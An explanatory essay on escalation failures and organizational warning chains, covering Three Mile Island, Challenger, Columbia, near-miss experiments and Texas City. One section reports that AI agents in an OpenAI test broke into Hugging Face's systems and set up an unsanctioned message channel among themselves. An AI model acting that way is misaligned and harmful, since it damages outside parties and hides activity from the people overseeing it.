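# How warnings of dangerous events fail to reach company leaders and regulators, from the space shuttle to AI developers

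## How a warning travels from the person who sees it to the authority that must be told

Before many industrial accidents, someone inside the organization saw the danger, but the people who could have acted on it did not know about it or did not know how serious it was. Sociologists and accident investigators have studied this pattern for decades, and it has more recently appeared in incidents at companies that build AI.

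The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, is a well-documented example of a lost warning. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there, apparently misled by a rising water level, interfered with the emergency cooling. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, someone shut a backup valve after about twenty minutes, and nothing serious came of it. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then warned that operators needed more precise instructions for such an event. That warning "fell between the cracks," in the words of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Thirteen months after the warning, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100,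 and water no longer covered much of the reactor core. The commission concluded that heeding the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident.

Escalation means passing a warning, or news of an observed event, to someone with more authority to act on it. Notification means telling a regulator, the police or an affected outside party about an event. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox escalated a warning, but nobody notified the utilities that ran the company's reactors. An escalation failure occurs when someone in or working for an organization knows of a danger but the people able to act on it or report it do not know.

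Davis-Besse was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Organizations can learn from near misses without suffering the harm, but only if someone is required to record them. A reportable event is one that a law or company rule says must be reported to a named person or authority. Whoever defines that category decides much of what leaders later hear. The utility at Three Mile Island did not require its staff to report and track faults in equipment outside the class "safety-related," and the relief valve was outside that class. Lawmakers in American states and in Europe have similarly had to decide which AI incidents must be reported.

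### The five steps of the reporting chain

Before an authority learns of a dangerous event, people must notice the event, interpret it, pass the warning upward, decide whether to notify the authority, and then do so. A warning can stop at any of these five steps, and a remedy aimed at the wrong one will do little to help.

Sometimes nobody notices the danger, so even people willing to speak up have nothing to report. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that a signal had been sent to close the relief valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators believed the valve was closed because of the light, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

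More often, people see the warning sign but think it is harmless. The plant's procedures told operators to shut the backup valve if the pipe behind the relief valve got hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks before the accident, but the operators had left the valve open.

Passing on a warning takes time and attention, and organizations often set aside neither. At Three Mile Island, reports of trouble at other nuclear plants went first to analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions for screening the reports. Routing the reports sometimes took several months, and the reviewer in the training department often took several more to get to them. The utility also had no group to receive employees' safety concerns.

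Some evidence also suggests that hierarchy itself discourages people from passing ideas up. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied about 10,000 assessments of ideas for new products and processes at a large consumer goods company. In some instances, middle managers passed fewer ideas up when the hierarchy around them was steeper. In laboratory experiments, people became much less willing to send ideas upward when they believed their effort gave them no control over the outcome, while fear of criticism for a mistake played a minor role. Fear may well matter more for warnings than for product ideas, since older studies reviewed in the paper found people especially reluctant to bring superiors bad news. Still, the result suggests that a promise not to punish people who speak up is only part of a remedy, because employees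 who never learn what became of their last warning have little reason to send another.

A warning can also arrive and change nothing. After an incident in April 1978, an operator at Three Mile Island complained to superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action. More recently, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes New York Times reporting that two employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told top executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives answered that the tests had to move quickly. If leaders understood a warning and chose to carry on, the fault lies in their decision, which a better route for warnings would not have changed.

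The last step is telling someone outside the organization. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company did not inform its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, did not alert the utilities either, although one of its officials had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error.

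### Structural secrecy and normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed two terms to describe how warnings stall when nobody means to stop them. They came from her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and she applied them again after the loss of Columbia.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan defines structural secrecy as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight." Senior people may know that a fault exists, but they can judge how serious it is only through the analysis of the group that works on it. Each level bases its assessment on the conclusions of the level below, so a review with four tiers can amount to four readings of the same analysis. Division of work, layers of rank and rules about what goes in a report are enough to produce this effect. The screening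 of reports at Three Mile Island seems to fit the definition, because the people who sorted the reports could not tell which ones mattered, and it was months before anyone who could tell saw them.

Normalization of deviance happens earlier, when people interpret the warning. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls information "normalized" if people first took it as a signal of potential danger and it was then "reinterpreted as acceptable and non-deviant" in official decisions. The first decision is the critical one. A group expects no damage, finds some, analyzes it and judges it tolerable, and that judgment becomes the precedent for the next, slightly worse case, though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

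Vaughan also describes three kinds of signal that make this easy. A mixed signal is a bad result followed by several good ones, which lead people to believe they have fixed the problem. A weak signal is hard to decipher, or comes from circumstances so unusual that nobody expects them again. A routine signal occurs so often that its recurrence reassures people that the machine is behaving as predicted. Weeks of high temperature in a pipe could easily become a routine signal.

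The two processes reinforce each other. Once a working group has decided that a warning sign is normal, it reports the sign as normal, and the people above it have no independent reason to doubt the report.

Vaughan distinguishes structural secrecy from individual secrecy, in which people deliberately try to keep bad news from top management. Establishing individual secrecy requires evidence that someone understood how serious a problem was and intentionally hid it, such as an instruction to leave something out of a report. Vaughan went looking for misconduct at NASA but changed her mind when she found in the archives that people had followed the agency's rules, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her finding about NASA does not show that concealment is rare in other organizations, and a company that had hidden something could use "structural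 secrecy" as a convenient label.

Ordinary disagreement about risk is another explanation. The warning reaches the people in charge with its evidence attached, but competent people weigh it differently, and one side turns out to be wrong. Vaughan found that the engineers were divided even on the eve of the Challenger launch. After an accident, the losing side's memo looks like a clear warning because everyone now knows which of the many worries was right. A memo that was right in hindsight is therefore not enough to tell these explanations apart. An investigator has to establish what each person knew at the time and what the documents sent upward contained.

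### What a second channel adds

Some invented numbers show how easily a chain of well-meaning people can lose a warning. Suppose a warning must pass through five levels, and each level passes it on with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Every level does its job four times out of five, and the leaders still miss two warnings in three.

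Now add a direct channel, say a safety office that any employee can write to and that reports straight to the top. Suppose it gets the warning through only half the time, and that its failures have nothing to do with failures in the management chain. The leaders now miss the warning only if both routes fail:

1 − (0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

If each of five levels passes on 80 percent of warnings, about one in three reaches the authority. Adding a mediocre second channel raises that to two in three. Without the second channel, each level would have to pass on about 92 percent of warnings to do as well. Engineers use the same principle of redundancy when they add backup parts, and *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) built it into a theory of organizational reliability.

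The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two routes work independently. Suppose that in half of all cases everyone involved, including the safety office staff, believes the sign is normal, so nobody reports it by either route. In the other half, the figures above hold. The management chain alone then delivers about 16 percent of warnings and the two routes together about 33 percent, so the second route adds 17 percentage points instead of 34. If everyone shares the belief in every case, it adds nothing. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests this worry is realistic. The agency's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and they did not hear of a problem unless engineers had already defined it as serious. A safety office in that position cannot form an independent view of the danger, even if it has its own reporting line.

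Warnings from independent observers can also fail because they all depend on the same organizations to pass them on. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, an official at the NRC and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, each pointed out the hazard. But all three depended on the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, or the NRC to alert the plants, and neither did. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer the Tennessee Valley engineer.

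The example also assumes that each level's chance of passing on a warning stays at 0.8, but people change what they forward depending on how many levels are above them. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz predicted that middle managers would forward more proposals when they had more superiors to recheck them. Reitzig and Maciejovsky found cases of the opposite in their company data. If a taller hierarchy lowers each level's chance from 0.8 to 0.7, only 17 percent of warnings get through five levels.

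### The cost of escalating everything

Telling everyone to escalate everything would help more true alarms reach the top, but a channel that lets more of them through will usually let in more false ones too. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, an organization rejects more good proposals when several people must approve each one in turn, and accepts more bad ones when any one of those people can approve a proposal alone. The same tradeoff should hold for warnings.

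Three Mile Island also had too many alarms. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The plant's designers had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days. Operators who work under that many alarms for months learn to ignore them, so too many warnings can themselves produce normalization.

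Leaders have the same limits as operators. A rule from the political economist Anthony Downs, cited in the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, holds that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. In another invented case, staff see 1,000 unusual events in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and leaders have time to look into 100. If staff send up all 1,000 unsorted, the leaders will on average examine one of the dangerous ten. If a filter passes on 80 percent of the dangerous events and 10 percent of the harmless ones, about 107 reach the leaders. The filter drops two dangerous events, but the leaders will on average examine seven or eight of the ten instead of one.

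So some filtering is unavoidable, and someone who sets a report aside has not necessarily done anything wrong. A warning is less likely to be lost if the people filtering reports can recognize a dangerous event and someone checks what they discard.

### Who sees an AI incident first, and who can report it

At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the first person to see an incident may be a researcher reading the records of a training run, an on-call engineer answering an alert, an investigator reviewing accounts for misuse, or a contractor testing or rating a model's answers. Automated monitors often detect the incident first, but a person still has to interpret the alert.

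OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several of these observers in an incident in which the company's AI agents (models that take actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' unexpected behavior in late May, weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the agents had set up a way to exchange messages. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. By the company's own account, the main difficulty was interpreting the signs and passing them upward, rather than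 noticing them.

OpenAI's planned changes target those steps. It is drawing up severity levels that determine which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate, which amounts to a written filter. It also plans to specify who may pause or end a test and who coordinates notifying affected parties.

Executives, lawyers and the heads of security or policy normally decide whether to tell outsiders about an incident, and they are far fewer than the people who can see it. Others can disclose it without the company's approval. Outside evaluators may publish what they find, if the company gives them access. Employees and contractors can go to a regulator or a journalist at some personal risk, as did the workers who spoke to the New York Times without authorization about the warnings at OpenAI. The injured party may also find out on its own. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, four days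 before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents and told Hugging Face.

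## The Challenger and Columbia shuttle losses

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. Seven people died in each accident. Both times, engineers had seen the danger and told their managers, but the officials who could have stopped Challenger's launch or ordered a closer look at Columbia did not learn how worried the engineers were. NASA had reorganized after Challenger partly to fix this problem, but the loss of Columbia showed that little of the improvement had lasted.

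### How O-ring damage became an accepted risk

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were stacks of steel segments filled with fuel. Where two segments met, a tongue on one fitted into a groove on the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap. At ignition, pressure from the burning fuel pushed the primary ring into the gap, sealing the joint within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. Hot gas leaking past both rings could burn through the casing and destroy the shuttle.

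Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test. Thiokol filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the firing pressure, and the joint opened where its designers expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed and recommended a redesign. In January 1979 a branch chief at Marshall wrote to his superior that Thiokol's position on the joint was "completely unacceptable." The commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received a copy.

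By late 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the pressure had built up. They moved the joint into the class of parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so more senior managers signed a waiver in March 1983 and flights continued. Several of the managers involved told the commission that they had still expected the secondary ring to seal in all but the worst cases.

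Meanwhile the boosters kept coming back with damaged rings:

| Flight | What engineers found | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Nothing; the damage did not come up at the next top-level review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Fly on, because the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inch and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in the laboratory |
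| January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings and, for the first time, heat damage to a secondary ring, on the coldest launch so far (53°F) | "Accept risk" |
| April 1985 | At the nozzle joint, 0.171 inch gone from a primary ring that had never sealed, and erosion of the secondary ring | A formal constraint on launches, which the booster manager then waived flight by flight |

The 1984 decision relied on a margin of about 5 percent between the most damage engineers thought possible and the damage they knew a ring could survive. Fourteen months later, a ring suffered almost twice that supposed maximum. Marshall blamed the nozzle joint's leak test and raised its air pressure. The higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. The Rogers Commission calculated that nozzle joints had shown damage on 12 percent of flights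 at the original test pressure, 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the second. People at both Marshall and Thiokol knew that raising the test pressure was connected to the damage.

Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint required someone to resolve a problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed the constraint in July 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row. Marshall's head of engineering wanted long-open problems closed, so in December Thiokol asked NASA to close this one, although nobody had fixed the joint. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff logged the request on December 18 and marked the problem closed on January 23. Mulloy called the closure an error and said it was why the constraint never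 came up at Challenger's readiness review. But the top-level review took place on January 15, before the problem was marked closed, so only the December entry could explain the omission there.

Reports also lost detail as they moved up through management. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis identified low temperature as a cause of leakage. At the top-level review, Marshall presented one chart, which listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. NASA headquarters did receive a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985. The Rogers Commission thought this history should have prompted a repair before the next flight, but the briefers had recommended continuing to fly. Jesse Moore, the top shuttle official at headquarters, did not know about the launch constraint or the engineers' worry about cold.

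### The night of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Their own tests had shown that O-rings sprang back more slowly in the cold. They had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at about the speed the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, said that sealing the joint with a cold ring was like trying to fill a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

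The first conference call began at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. He advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program from Houston. Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the concern but did not call Aldrich. Reinartz later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that the decision not to alert Aldrich was his.

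A longer call started at 8:45. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and their vice president, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that far more had leaked on the 53°F flight, but he said he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy then asked for the view of Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs and normally signed its launch recommendations. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

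Marshall's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have said that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, which became half an hour. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice president then made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the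 worst erosion seen, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary ring as a backup in 1982.

Kilminster came back on the line at about 11:00 and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Because the line had been on mute, Marshall's managers had not heard the engineers object a second time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. They told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

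Soon afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. Neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that his level was responsible for the matter and had settled it, and that nobody had broken a launch rule. At 5:00 a.m. he told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. with its booster joints at about 31°F.

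NASA certified each shuttle through four levels of review, starting with the contractors at Level IV and ending at headquarters with Level I. The objection got no higher than Level III:

| Level | Who was responsible | What they knew of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA headquarters | Nothing |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, Johnson Space Center | Nothing |
| **The objection stopped here** | | |
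| III | Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall | The recommendation against launching and its reversal, but not the full extent of the engineers' continued opposition |
| IV | Morton Thiokol | Everything |

The launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center did not know either. Lucas knew the outline, but as head of Marshall he was outside the chain that decided on launches. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call, which surprised the Rogers Commission.

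Aldrich did receive a different warning that morning, about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had concluded that it was unsafe to launch, but its representative told Aldrich's meeting only that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a small, unquantified risk, and NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it did not sound like the way Rockwell usually refused. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange suggests that a warning from Thiokol might have failed even if it had gone directly to Aldrich, had it been worded as cautiously as Rockwell's.

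### What the flight records showed about temperature

The managers on the call had looked for a link between cold and damage only among flights that had damage. Seven earlier flights had damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those temperatures alone show no clear pattern. The link to cold appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, while the Rogers Commission counted damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. One of those twenty could not be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea.

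Leaving that flight out, seven of 23 had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among those seven is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since it draws the line between cold and warm after looking at the data. The four cold flights also all came after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test on these joints. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, against two of the eleven warm ones.

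Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, carried out a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which here assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature. For one primary ring at temperature t in degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was roughly

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

At 31°F this gives p ≈ 0.82, so about five of the six primary rings in these joints should have suffered some damage. Because a damaged ring does not necessarily cause a joint to fail, they also estimated the chance that gas would get past both rings. They put the probability of a catastrophic failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F.

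No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so these figures extend the line 22 degrees beyond the data, and the exact values are unreliable. But a table that NASA and Thiokol already had showed that the risk rose as the temperature fell. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening felt it had to prove that the motor would not work. The estimate shows how unreasonable that standard was. At a 13 percent risk, the launch would probably have succeeded, so nobody could have proved in advance that it would fail.

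### Misconduct, or a mistake within the rules?

The Rogers Commission blamed failures of communication and judgment. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer." It also described a program under pressure to fly more often. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned to fly 24 a year by 1990.

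Diane Vaughan's research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) persuaded her instead that there had been no misconduct. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, she examined whether managers had broken NASA's rules and concluded that even the waivers had followed procedure. On her reading, Marshall expected Boisjoly to support his objection with numbers, as it expected of every engineer. She thought schedule pressure mattered mostly because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal, and she did not think the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a timetable.

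Some of the testimony fits her account better than it fits a cover-up. Mulloy had asked for the full history of O-ring damage after the cold flight of January 1985. He told Lucas about Thiokol's concern before the launch and showed him Thiokol's signed recommendation. Even the engineers had accepted considerable risk. Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, and McDonald had signed Thiokol's December request to close the O-ring problem.

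The claim that everyone followed the rules is less well supported. The Rogers Commission said in one chapter that no system forced managers at every level to consider launch constraints, but in another it cited a NASA requirement to take such constraints to Level II. If the requirement applied, Marshall broke it for months. Aldrich also testified that Marshall and headquarters had bypassed him on the O-rings in the summer of 1985, against the program's documented reporting channels.

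The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known criticism of Vaughan in a 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents*. He thought the launch decision was an exercise of organizational power, and wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." The caucus in Utah supports him. The engineers in the room had not come to see a launch at 31°F as normal. After an important customer objected, four managers overruled them and gave them no further say. Vaughan's account can explain why the managers found the risk tolerable, but it is weaker on why they prevailed over the people who knew the seals best. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him, while Boisjoly said he felt the pressure strongly. The testimony is not enough to establish how much it affected the others in the room.

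The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Rogers Commission's work later in 1986, blamed several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol and disagreed that communication was the underlying problem. The committee's view is useful because enough people had enough information to ground the shuttle in 1985. But communication probably did matter on the last night. Both Lucas and the launch director said they would have objected or stopped the launch if they had known what the engineers thought. Their statements should be discounted a little because they made them after seven people had died, but Hardy had said during the call that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

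### Columbia's foam strike and the requests for pictures

On January 16, 2003, a little over a minute after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), nobody noticed at the time, and staff found the strike the next day in a routine review of launch film. The foam had made a hole in the heat-resistant panels on the front edge of the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days after launch, hot gas got in and destroyed the wing from inside.

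The history of the foam resembles that of the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of its 2003 report, shows that early shuttle engineers considered foam loss dangerous. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them, and the original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. The tank still shed debris on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and the shuttles returned. Managers gradually came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. Managers classified that event as less serious than earlier losses from the same spot, and let two more shuttles fly, the second of them Columbia, before the analysis was complete.

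Engineers could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests:

- On January 17 the head of the group that reviewed launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. Hale agreed to look into it, and on January 22 he telephoned a Defense Department representative, who began to identify suitable equipment.
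- On January 21 a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that operated the shuttles, asked Lambert Austin, a manager at the Johnson Space Center. Austin telephoned the Defense Department to find out what was possible.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the strike, emailed his own engineering management to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He learned the next day that shuttle managers were not asking for any.

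Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, heard from Austin that someone was seeking pictures. She asked other senior managers whether any of them required the images. None did, so she stopped the effort, which ended the first two requests. She did not ask the team assessing the strike. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003), in the New York Times, reported that Ham had not known of the three requests, and that a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Both accounts can be true if Ham knew that somebody had asked about pictures but not who wanted them or why.

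Besides the three requests, the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the copy of its findings published by Spaceflight Now. For example, an astronaut had filmed the fuel tank as it fell away, but mission control never asked him to send down the video, which might have shown the missing foam.

The burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, as it had in 1986. To get pictures, they had to show a mandatory need for them, but they could not establish how bad the damage was without pictures.

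### How the analysis lost its caveats

Without photographs, the team had to estimate the damage with a computer model called Crater. Engineers had checked the model against tests with small pieces of foam, about 3 cubic inches each. The team estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size. Crater predicted that such a piece would cut all the way through the heat-shield tiles. The engineers discounted this prediction because the model had overestimated the damage from small pieces.

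They presented their results on January 24. In the title of the most important slide, they described the test data as indicating "conservatism," meaning that the real damage should be less than the model predicted. The warning that this strike was far outside the test data was at the bottom, in small type. A manager then summarized the presentation aloud for Ham's team. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he mentioned that the size of the foam and the point of impact were uncertain, but added that the analysts had so far seen no threat to the flight. Ham repeated to the group that there was no safety issue for this mission, though some repairs might be needed afterwards, but left out the uncertainty.

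Within one morning, "we cannot be sure, because our model does not cover this case" had become "there is no safety problem." This could happen without anyone lying, because each speaker kept the conclusion and left out some of the reasons for doubting it, much as Marshall had cut 18 pages to one chart in 1985. The engineers also contributed by choosing the reassuring title.

After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a panel from a shuttle wing, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. The board also concluded that an attempt to rescue the crew with another shuttle would have been very risky but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight. This is why the failed requests for pictures mattered, even though managers had thought the pictures pointless because they believed nothing could be done.

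### Why the changes made after Challenger did not prevent this

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joints, which caused no further accidents. It also set up a new safety office at headquarters and moved control of the shuttle program there, so that problems could not stay within a single center. In 1996 it moved control back to the Johnson Space Center. The shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over roughly a decade, and many safety staff left.

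The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a strong safety organization but instead found decisions that were "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic in nature." Safety staff attended the important meetings, unlike in 1986, but said little. Their offices depended on the shuttle program for money and on its engineers for analysis, which is why later reformers have strongly emphasized independence. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day during a flight but met only five times in sixteen days, which does not fit the idea of a mistake made within the rules.

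Schedule pressure had also returned. NASA had promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and treating the foam as a serious problem would have delayed the flights needed to meet that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam." It traced those practices through the agency's budgets to decisions in Congress and the White House. The Board found that both shuttles were lost partly because of "the failure of NASA's organizational system."

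Vaughan worked with the board, so this is not independent confirmation of her theory. According to a history volume published by NASA (2006), the board gave organizational causes equal weight partly at her urging. The record is better evidence for her theory, because it shows that different managers, working on a different part of the shuttle, came to accept a danger in much the same way.

### Experiments on near misses

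Two accidents at one agency cannot show how common this pattern is elsewhere, but experiments can isolate one part of it, the effect of having escaped disaster before. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to read about a project manager's decisions on a space mission and rate the manager. Participants read different endings, in which the mission succeeded, escaped disaster by luck, or failed. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

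In the second set of experiments, participants decided each day whether to drive a vehicle, which could damage its wheels, or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on the chance of failure, but the group that also received a paragraph about near misses took more risk. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes a version of the game in which the vehicle was a Mars rover and a severe storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of the people who knew the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

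Some of that could be sensible learning, because a vehicle that has survived several storms may be sturdier than the data suggest. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that such learning did not account for the result. The participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every shuttle launch had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38 percent chance of the 24 straight successes that preceded Challenger.

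The experiments provide a plausible psychological basis for normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of danger signs as normal, and show that NASA's own people were susceptible. They did not test the organizational part of Vaughan's theory. Participants saw the warning directly and decided alone, with no customer, schedule or superior to satisfy. None inherited a colleague's signed decision that the last case was acceptable, and they had little to lose if the vehicle failed. The effect could be larger in a real organization for those reasons, or smaller because experts check each other's work.

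Later studies found that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People became less careful when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Boisjoly and Mulloy drew opposite lessons from the same blackened grease in early 1985, which is at least consistent with this result.

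Studies of real organizations point in a similar direction. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems recorded on NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff were more likely to recognize near misses when the agency's leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, and other changes at NASA over those two decades may have contributed to it. A study of American airlines by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, which Georgetown University has also described, used data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of it.

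## The Texas City refinery explosion and the measures that hid the danger

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. Unlike the O-ring problem, the danger at Texas City was known to senior people, because plant managers had told executives more than once that the refinery was in poor condition. But BP judged safety mainly by how often workers got hurt, and by that measure the refinery was improving.

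### How the tower overflowed

The refinery was restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. Its 170-foot tower separates lighter liquids from heavier ones. Operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without draining any, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report on the explosion by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A backup alarm for high levels never went off.

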